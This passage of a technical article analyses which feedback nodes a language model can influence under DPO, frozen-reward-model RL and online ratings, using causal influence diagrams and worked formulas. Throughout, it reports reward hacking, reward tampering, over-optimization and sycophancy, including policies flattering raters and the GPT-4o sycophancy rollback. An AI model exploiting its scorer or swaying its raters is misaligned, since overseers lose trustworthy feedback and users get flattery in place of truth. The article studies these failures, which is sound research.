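# What a language model can influence in its own feedback: fixed preference data, frozen reward models and fresh human ratings

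## What are the feedback nodes, and what does it mean for a policy to influence one?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, to make the model more helpful or less harmful. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a human rater reads a prompt with two outputs and records which is better. This record is called a label. Developers use many labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number called the score. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Each such change is called an update. Researchers call the language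 model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. Most methods also discourage the policy from moving far from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model.

Not every pipeline has all of these parts. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Some developers replace the reward model with an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Here, "scorer" means either a reward model or an AI judge. A scorer is frozen if its parameters stay the same while the policy trains against it. Training is offline when the outputs and labels exist before it starts, and online when the current policy generates new outputs for a scorer or rater to assess. A round is one cycle of collecting labels, fitting a scorer if there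 is one, and training the policy. A developer may run one round or many.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* that human feedback is often noisy, inconsistent or biased, especially on complex responses. A reward model that learns from such feedback can pass these faults on to the policy. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a common case in which reward models pick up spurious correlations between ratings and surface features such as length, bullet points or a confident tone, and the policy learns to produce those features. A policy that does this exploits an existing fault in the reward model without changing the model itself.

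Outputs might also change whatever assesses them. A flattering answer may make a rater more generous, or months of such answers may change what the rater looks for. *REALab* (2020), which introduces a simulated environment for studying such problems, argues that any feedback mechanism will be "influenceable", because a system's actions might affect how its user gives feedback later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses reward tampering, in which a system gains reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task. The kind of training determines which of these forms of influence are possible. Even when a policy can influence its feedback, training may not reward it for doing so.

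### The four nodes

A feedback node is any variable that lies between an output and the update. Four of them recur in every kind of preference training or are conspicuous by their absence:

- the score of an output, which is the number a scorer returns for one output to one prompt;
- the scorer's parameters, which fix how it turns any output into a score;
- a rater's judgement, which is what the rater concludes about one particular output or pair;
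- a rater's standards, which are the lasting habits and criteria the rater brings to every item.

The label is a feedback node too, but it normally just records the judgement.

A policy influences a node if the node would have had a different value when the policy produced a different output. By this definition, outputs routinely influence their own scores, as they should, because a scorer that gave every output the same score would be useless. Influence over the scorer's parameters is more serious because it changes the scores of the policy's future outputs.

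The two human nodes, a rater's individual judgements and the rater's standards, are related in the same way. A flattering answer that wins a comparison it should have lost has changed one judgement. If a rater, after some weeks of flattering answers, begins to mark down any answer without praise, whatever its source, the flattery has changed the rater's standards.

A person's standards can change while their underlying wishes stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) distinguishes a person's unobservable reward function from how the person uses it to state preferences. The study tried three ways of influencing how people state preferences: showing them the quantities that a mathematical model of preference assumes they use, training them to follow such a model, and changing the wording of the question. Such training aims to change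 a rater's standards without changing what the rater ultimately wants. The researchers intervened deliberately, and whether a policy's outputs can do something similar by accident is a separate empirical question.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram makes the idea of influence precise. It is a graph without loops in which arrows run from causes to effects. Decision nodes (squares) stand for what an agent chooses, utility nodes (diamonds) for the quantities whose sum it maximises, and chance nodes (circles) for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link, which marks something the agent can observe when it chooses. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) say the other arrows should be drawn so that a directed path runs from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention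 on X could affect Y.

In a round where a rater's judgement serves directly as the reward, the prompt has an information link to the output, the output has an arrow to the judgement, and the judgement has an arrow to the reward. The rater's standards also have an arrow to the judgement. If outputs can shift those standards, the diagram needs one more arrow, from the output to the standards the rater will apply to later items. Adding that arrow makes a claim about people, which needs evidence from outside the diagram.

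An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when its decision can affect its utility through X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* with a hypothetical agent that has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility.

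In symbols, let U be total utility and let pa be what the agent observes. Write X_d for the value X would have taken under an alternative decision d, and U with subscript X_d for the utility that would follow if X took that value while everything else ran on from the actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, some observation pa that can actually occur and some decision d give

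$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}\,].$$

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, stated the definition in this form, under the shorter name "control incentive".

Nobody could evaluate those expectations for a real training pipeline, but *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and colleagues, gives a test that needs only the shape of the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive arises for at least one choice of the numerical relationships that the arrows represent.

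The proof covers two cases. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot alter X or X cannot alter utility, so replacing X with X_d doesn't change utility. For the case where a path exists, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) constructs an example in which the incentive must be present. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and utility is the last copy. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is forced to the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility falls to 0.

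The standard illustration is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and receives utility from clicks. The user arrives with original opinions, which the posts may change into influenced opinions, and those affect what the user clicks on. Two nodes, the influenced opinions and the clicks, lie on a directed path from posts to utility. The original opinions also affect clicks, but they are upstream of the decision, so the system has neither the means nor the incentive to control them. The influenced opinions are worrying because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Posts that stir up strong emotion would then raise utility through their effect on the user as well as through their content.

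A rater is in much the same position as that user. Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe that people must see a system's behaviour before they can evaluate it, so they are on the path from behaviour to feedback. The incentive exists even in single-step interactions, though the researchers expect the effect to be stronger in longer ones.

### What a path leaves open

The criterion can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. If a path exists, an incentive is compatible with the graph, but Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often one is present in such cases. The graph also doesn't measure the strength of an effect, so a path through a rater's standards looks the same whether a thousand outputs change those standards greatly or barely at all. Finally, the method requires the analyst to know the causal structure in advance.

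A path also does not show whether the influence is bad. A correct and clear answer gets its reward through the rater's judgement, just as a flattering one does. The incentive to control the judgement covers both, so distinguishing them requires some account of what makes a judgement good.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the criterion can miss such influence. One proposed repair for the recommender was to base its utility on clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions are then no longer on the path to utility, so the design passes the criterion. But if engineers fitted the prediction model to past clicks, different reactions to posts would have led to different clicks, different predictions and a different trained policy. The recommender's behaviour would then be tuned to how its posts affect people,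 even though the diagram contains no path through their influenced opinions. The paper concludes that the graphical analysis is reliable only when the rules linking the non-decision variables to their causes do not themselves depend on one another.

The same point applies to reward models. Developers fit a reward model to labels from raters who could be persuaded when they labeled the data. A policy that trains against it may learn to write in a way that persuades raters, even if no rater ever sees its output. The criterion doesn't count this as influence on the raters during training, because it concerns causal routes and the persuasive style comes from what the reward model learned earlier.

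In these diagrams, "utility" means what training selects for. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on safety frameworks, call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". This is most obvious when all learning happens offline, because the deployed policy then has fixed parameters and receives no reward. They keep the fiction because the policy still behaves as if it were maximising the training reward, so the incentives help to predict what it does. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The training process meets that definition, but the trained network generally does not, because it stops adapting once its parameters stop changing.

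Networks sometimes learn a goal other than the one their reward expressed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters later placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end. A diagram of its training would have shown the coin as utility, but the agent had not learned to pursue the coin. Similarly, a policy might learn to flatter raters only because flattering outputs scored well, without anything in the network that amounts to a wish to please or deceive anyone.

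### Three tests for each node

For any node in any pipeline one can ask:

1. Can the policy's outputs change it?
2. Does that change lead on to reward?
3. Does the update credit the path, in the sense that it reinforces outputs for having gained reward that way?

The graphical criterion is met when the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes along the same path. Keeping the questions separate is useful because outputs can change a variable as a side effect. Carey distinguishes an incentive to control a variable from an "impact incentive", where pursuing reward changes the variable whether or not that change contributes to the reward. For example, a recommender may show persuasive videos because users already want to click on them, and the users' preferences may then shift without bringing it any more reward. Similarly, an output might change what a rater believes about a historical event,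 but this doesn't affect the policy's feedback if the rater never labels anything that the belief bears on.

Question 3 is about the arithmetic of training. The diagrams describe what an optimal policy would gain, but an actual update works from particular numbers that the algorithm attaches to particular outputs. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an output y to a prompt x moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

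$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for that output and π_θ(y | x) is the probability the policy gave it. The larger the reward, the harder the update pushes that probability up. Suppose now that y nudges a rater's standards, so that outputs a week later receive higher ratings. The gain turns up in the rewards of the later outputs and reinforces those. Nothing in r(x, y) reflects it, so the update does not reinforce y for what it did to the rater. A route can run all the way from output to reward and still go uncredited. An algorithm that added later rewards to the account of earlier outputs, as reinforcement learning over long episodes commonly does, would credit it.

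Designers can also choose which routes from action to reward to credit. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) shows how to train an agent on only those effects of its actions that reach reward without passing through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences. The agent can still affect the delicate part, but training does not reinforce it for doing so. This protects the delicate part only if that part can withstand unintended influence, which Carey regards as an open question in the cases discussed so far.

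### One round or the whole pipeline

The answers also depend on how much of the process the diagram covers. In a single round against a frozen reward model, the reward model's parameters are fixed before the policy writes anything, so no arrow can run from the policy's outputs to those parameters. If the diagram covers several rounds, with raters labeling the policy's outputs and developers refitting the reward model between rounds, there is a path from early outputs through the labels to later parameters. The claim that a policy cannot influence its reward model is therefore incomplete without a time period.

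The choice of which part to treat as the agent can have a similar effect. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that estimates the expected reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment lies on the path from action to utility. The future state is no longer on that path if we treat only the inner function that picks the highest estimate as the agent, because the estimate is already fixed when the function chooses. The program and any harm it might do to its environment are the same in both cases, so a reassuring result from the narrower diagram is weak evidence of safety by itself.

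In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle a process with many decisions. The first is to fix every decision but one and apply the single-decision criterion to what remains. This works for studying one round, but it ignores that policies in other rounds would adapt. The second is to treat the entire sequence as a single decision made at the start. This captures effects across rounds but no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

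For preference training, the second option has a further drawback. It assumes that something selects policies for their total reward over the whole sequence of rounds, but in an ordinary pipeline each update uses only the scores from its own round. A path from early outputs to later reward may therefore exist without any update crediting those outputs for that reward. Developers can reintroduce the credit if they run several complete pipelines and keep the policy with the best final ratings. They then select for whatever produced those ratings, including any effect that early outputs had on the raters.

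## What can a policy influence when it is trained by direct preference optimization on fixed data?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) on fixed data is the simplest kind of preference training to analyse, because the raters finish before the policy begins to change. In the procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a developer samples pairs of outputs from the reference policy, people label the better output in each pair, and the policy then trains on the stored pairs. Developers can also reuse a public dataset instead of collecting new labels.

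### Deriving the loss

The method starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

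Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

In ordinary RLHF the developer estimates this hidden reward with a reward model r, and then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. It uses the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from π, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

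This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, whose probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one. Computing π_r directly is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output.

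Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Only policies are left. Write π_θ for the policy in training, y_w for the output the rater chose and y_l for the one the rater rejected. Let h(y) stand for an output's log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The loss on that pair is then

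$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. A developer fitting a reward model to the same labels would use the same formula, with the reward model's scores in place of the policy's scaled log-ratios.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1, a common setting, and after some training the policy gives the chosen output about 1.65 times the probability that the reference policy gave it, and the rejected output about 0.61 times. The two log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5, so the margin (the quantity inside σ) is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is about 0.525, the loss is about 0.644. At the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference policy, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

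The update on this pair moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

which raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The weight in front is 0.1 × 0.475, or about 0.0475, slightly below its starting value of 0.05. It keeps shrinking as the margin grows. If the rater had picked the other output, the margin would be −0.1, the loss about 0.744 and the weight about 0.0525, and the update would push the opposite way. The rater's whole contribution to the calculation is which output goes in which slot.

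The rest of the calculation uses only β, the prompt, two stored texts, and the probabilities that two models give those texts, so nothing is sampled from the policy. If the policy has started opening its answers with a compliment that raters would love, the loss is still 0.644 as long as neither stored text contains a compliment and their probabilities are unchanged. The policy-gradient update described earlier instead uses the reward for an output that the policy has just written.

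### The diagram

Drawn in order of time, the process is a chain:

$$\text{earlier model} \to \text{stored outputs} \to \text{judgements} \to \text{labels} \to \text{trained policy} \to \text{new outputs}$$

The raters' standards also have an arrow to the judgements. No arrow runs from the policy's new outputs back to anything before them, so those outputs cannot change the standards, judgements or labels used in its training, and there is no separate scorer for them to change. Every human node fails the first of the three tests, so the second and third are not needed.

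Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on safety frameworks, draw supervised learning in the same way. In their diagram, the answer and the correct label both have arrows to the reward, but the answer has no arrow to the label because the labels were generated independently. For DPO, the "answer" is the pair of probabilities the policy gives the stored texts. The policy can improve its result by changing those probabilities, but not by influencing the label.

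Their contrasting case is a system that predicts share prices and receives its label after people have traded on the prediction, so the prediction can affect its own label. If the system forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and traders trust it enough, the company may go bankrupt and the forecast will earn full reward. A policy trained by DPO on fixed data is more like a system trained on last year's prices. The policy may well influence people once it is deployed, but training did not reward it for doing so.

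In offline training, a policy cannot influence the labels it learns from, because they were fixed before training began. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish the contrast between offline and online training from the one between off-policy and on-policy learning, which depends on whether the outputs come from another source or from the current policy. Even if a stored output is exactly what the policy would have written on the first day of training, the policy cannot change its label. The loss formula itself does not prevent the policy from influencing labels, since developers can apply it equally well to pairs that people have freshly rated.

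### The implicit reward

The subtitle of the original DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". "Reward model" here refers to β log(π_θ/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward. In the worked pair, it is +0.05 for the chosen output and −0.05 for the rejected one. Every update changes the implicit reward, so a DPO policy might appear to be rewriting its own reward function.

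The implicit reward is only the policy's own probabilities on another scale. Training does not use it to judge whether an output was good, so it is not a feedback node. Raising it does not by itself reduce the loss. If the policy made both stored texts 20 times more probable, both implicit rewards would rise by 0.3, but the difference between them would stay at 0.1 and the loss at 0.644. The loss falls only when the implicit reward of the text labelled as preferred rises relative to that of the other text.

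A developer can use the implicit reward to score new outputs. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary DPO loss on human labels and adds a second term, which plain DPO lacks. In this term, the current policy writes outputs and is rewarded with their implicit rewards, minus a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy's new outputs are therefore scored, though no person rates them. When He, Guo and colleagues reduced the penalty almost to zero, the policy moved sharply away from the reference policy and the quality of its outputs fell, which they describe as reward hacking.

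### What the labels already contain

A policy trained on fixed data cannot influence the raters who labeled it, but the model that wrote the stored outputs could. If one of that model's answers won a comparison through flattery, the label doesn't show why it won, and each update on that pair makes the flattering answer more probable relative to the rejected answer. In the original procedure, the reference policy writes the outputs and the trained policy starts as a copy of it, so training strengthens whichever of that model's habits won comparisons.

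The responses in a preference dataset often come from a different model than the one being trained. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. A policy trained on such data can acquire persuasive habits that it did not have before training.

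*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined real datasets for one form of persuasion, the tendency of raters to prefer answers that agree with the user. The study used three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

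| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of that preference comes from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. I would give the bottom row more weight than the top one.

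On Chatbot Arena, voters favoured the more validating answer most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong, which is where agreement is most harmful. These figures are correlations, so the validating answer may have won because it was also clearer or more complete.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when such a pattern would affect a model's behaviour. Preference optimization increases sycophancy when the learned reward favours answers that affirm the user's stance over answers that correct it. How often real data produce such a reward is an empirical question. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may share the resulting bias, so a biased label can have unanimous support.

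A policy can also pick up the habits of whoever wrote the chosen outputs, even if those habits swayed no rater. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, answered a factual question correctly and then switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after it. In about half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen output and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected output, so the labels recorded only which model wrote each output. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

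Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected outputs lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the dataset contained almost no conversations of the kind tested, since only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact and none showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs made little difference, which suggests the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. The experiment is strong evidence that DPO transmits the habits of whichever model wrote the chosen outputs, but it provides no evidence about how human raters come to prefer those outputs.

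### Outputs that nobody rated

The other limit of fixed data concerns outputs that are not in it. Over-optimization occurs when training keeps improving its objective while the outputs get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that it affects DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of margin. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. Over-optimization was worst in the smallest model, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO or SLiC.

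The newest results again show that a policy can get better at fitting preference labels while getting worse at writing. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. As the model moved away from the reference policy, its accuracy at predicting human preferences on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined. DPO can still work well when developers tune it well. Before the decline, it achieved higher win rates than an online method at the same distance from the reference policy.

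The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected outputs, so it can fall even when the chosen output becomes less likely. In an example from *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the reference policy gives the chosen output a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.01. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.616, even though the chosen output is now half as likely. The total probability of all other outputs rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Cho and colleagues show that driving the rejected output's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one. They also observed probability moving to unrated outputs in practice.

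The scaling-law paper gives a more extreme example with three possible outputs. The data contain two labels, one from a rater who preferred the first output to the second and one from a rater who preferred the second to the first. The loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between the first two outputs or puts all of it on the third, which nobody has rated.

The freed probability goes to different outputs depending on the model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it can move to an output that was already likely before DPO, even one that is not preferred, and reproduces the effect with a half-billion-parameter model. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which trains a model to adjust sound settings, reports that after DPO with a low β, the model often failed to produce output in the required format. The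 paper attributes this to "tunnel-vision" on the two stored examples while every other probability shifts without supervision.

None of this gives the policy an incentive to influence its feedback. Suppose that the third output in the example above would charm any rater who read it. No rater reads it during training, so the loss would be the same if the output were dull or offensive, and the update cannot favour it for its effect on people. Rafailov and colleagues also found the drift in a toy problem with a small network, a tree of possible moves and a single stored preference. There was no human in the process to influence, yet DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

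A developer gains nothing by keeping raters away from the policy, because the two are already separate. The useful remedies address thin coverage in the data. Barla and colleagues attribute the fault to a lack of pessimism. With finite data, some estimated rewards are little better than guesses, but DPO treats them as exact. They train several policies on separate parts of the dataset and give each output roughly the lowest probability that any of those policies assigns it. This improved on DPO in models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead reweights the stored data to approximate what the current policy would write.

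*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that a policy trained offline is less prone to reward hacking, and that the dataset shows how far such hacking can go. This seems right about influence over raters but is too optimistic about behaviour in general, because a dataset does not show which responses outside it will become more likely. This drift can also combine with bias inherited from the data. In the scaling-law experiments, weaker models in particular extrapolated from simple features such as length. If flattery works the same way, which those experiments did not test, a policy could produce answers more flattering than any its raters saw.

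Over-optimization also gives developers a reason to bring new outputs into the process. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide to when training should stop, so the natural alternative is to sample outputs from several saved versions of the policy and have a person or a model judge them. In the instruction-following experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose among saved versions by a reward model's scores on held-out prompts. This kind of selection favours versions that the judge scores highly, even if the high scores come from flaws in its judgement. With only a few versions to choose from, the selection pressure is slight compared with that of thousands of updates, but it grows with every extra version or value of β that the developer tries.

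## What can a policy influence when it is trained against a frozen reward model?

Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model trains the policy on its own new outputs. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in many small steps. Unlike DPO on fixed data, this process can directly reinforce a habit that appears in none of the labelled outputs, if the reward model gives it a high score.

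### The diagram

Within one round, the causes of a score are:

$$\text{standards} \to \text{judgements} \to \text{labels} \to \text{parameters} \to \text{score} \leftarrow \text{output}$$

Training then uses the score to update the policy. The policy controls only the arrow on the right. Everything to the left of the score existed before the policy produced its first training output.

The policy's outputs change the score, the score serves as the reward, and the update reinforces outputs that score highly, so the score passes all three tests. Outputs cannot change the reward model's parameters, the labels it was trained on, or the judgements and standards behind those labels, so these all fail the first test. The policy therefore has an incentive to write whatever scores highly, but none to alter the reward model or the people who labelled its training data. This assumes that the scorer sees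 only the prompt and the output. An AI judge that can consult anything else needs a separate analysis.

The raters may still be working while the policy trains. If the developer shows them some of the policy's outputs halfway through, only to monitor progress, a charming answer could change what a rater thinks of the policy or how the rater approaches the next job. The answer to the first question then becomes yes. But the labels that trained the reward model were already collected, so the change in the rater can't increase the policy's reward in this round.

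### The optimum in numbers

The formula for the best policy, derived above for DPO, applies here directly. Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's answers to some prompt open with a compliment. The reward model scores those answers 1 higher than the rest, which all score the same, and the penalty β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each complimentary answer by an extra factor of e^(1/0.5), or about 7.39:

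$$\frac{0.1 \times 7.39}{0.1 \times 7.39 + 0.9} = \frac{0.739}{1.639} \approx 0.45.$$

Compliments rise from 10% of answers to about 45%. They would reach 23% with a penalty of 1 and 86% with a penalty of 0.25, and almost every answer would contain one with a penalty of 0.1.

The share stops at 45% because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If we count ordinary answers as scoring 0, the average score at the optimum is 0.45 and the KL penalty is 0.20, which leaves 0.25. A policy that always gave a compliment would average 1 but incur a penalty of 1.15, so it would do worse than an unchanged policy.

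This calculation is the same whatever the reason compliments score higher. The raters may have enjoyed them, or the complimentary answers in the labelled data may have been better answers.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* turns this calculation into a general condition. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false claim and 0 if it does not. The best policy's rate of endorsement then differs from the reference policy's by

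$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big),$$

where Z is the same rescaling constant as before. The covariance is positive when endorsing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than the others. Training amplifies sycophancy on a prompt exactly when that holds.

The compliment example agrees with the formula. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (7.39 − 1), or 0.575, and dividing by 1.639 gives 0.35, which is the rise from 10% to 45%. The rise also depends on the starting rate, as the factor 0.1 × 0.9 shows. If the reference policy gave compliments only 1% of the time, the same advantage in score would raise the rate to 7%.

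When the penalty is strong, the average scores of endorsing and correcting answers determine which kind becomes more common, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose the reference policy endorses and corrects equally often on a prompt. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Endorsements have the lower average, and with a penalty of 5 their share falls from 50% to 49%. With a penalty of 0.5 it rises above 99%, although a developer who compared only the averages would have predicted a fall.

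The researchers then measured how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others.

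This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change in a full training run, because the theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization, and the main test selected among replies without training a policy. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of each endorsing answer. In the compliment example, the smallest sufficient penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage. In practice, a program must detect endorsement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

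*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the problem in a released product. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

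In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the thumbs data reached training through a reward model. If so, the policy only had to write the kind of answer that earlier users had approved of, and did not need to influence anyone's rating. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do. The Chatbot Arena figures above fit that conjecture, since voters there also rate answers to their own prompts, but the figures don't come from a controlled test of it.

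Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and appeared to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' approval. The model's outputs therefore influenced its deployment through human judgements, an influence that a diagram of the training round would not show.

### Over-optimization of a fixed reward model

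Sycophancy is one of many features that a reward model may overvalue, and a policy optimized hard enough against that model will learn to exploit others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization increases. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized each policy against one of the smaller models and scored its outputs with both that model and the gold model.

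The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

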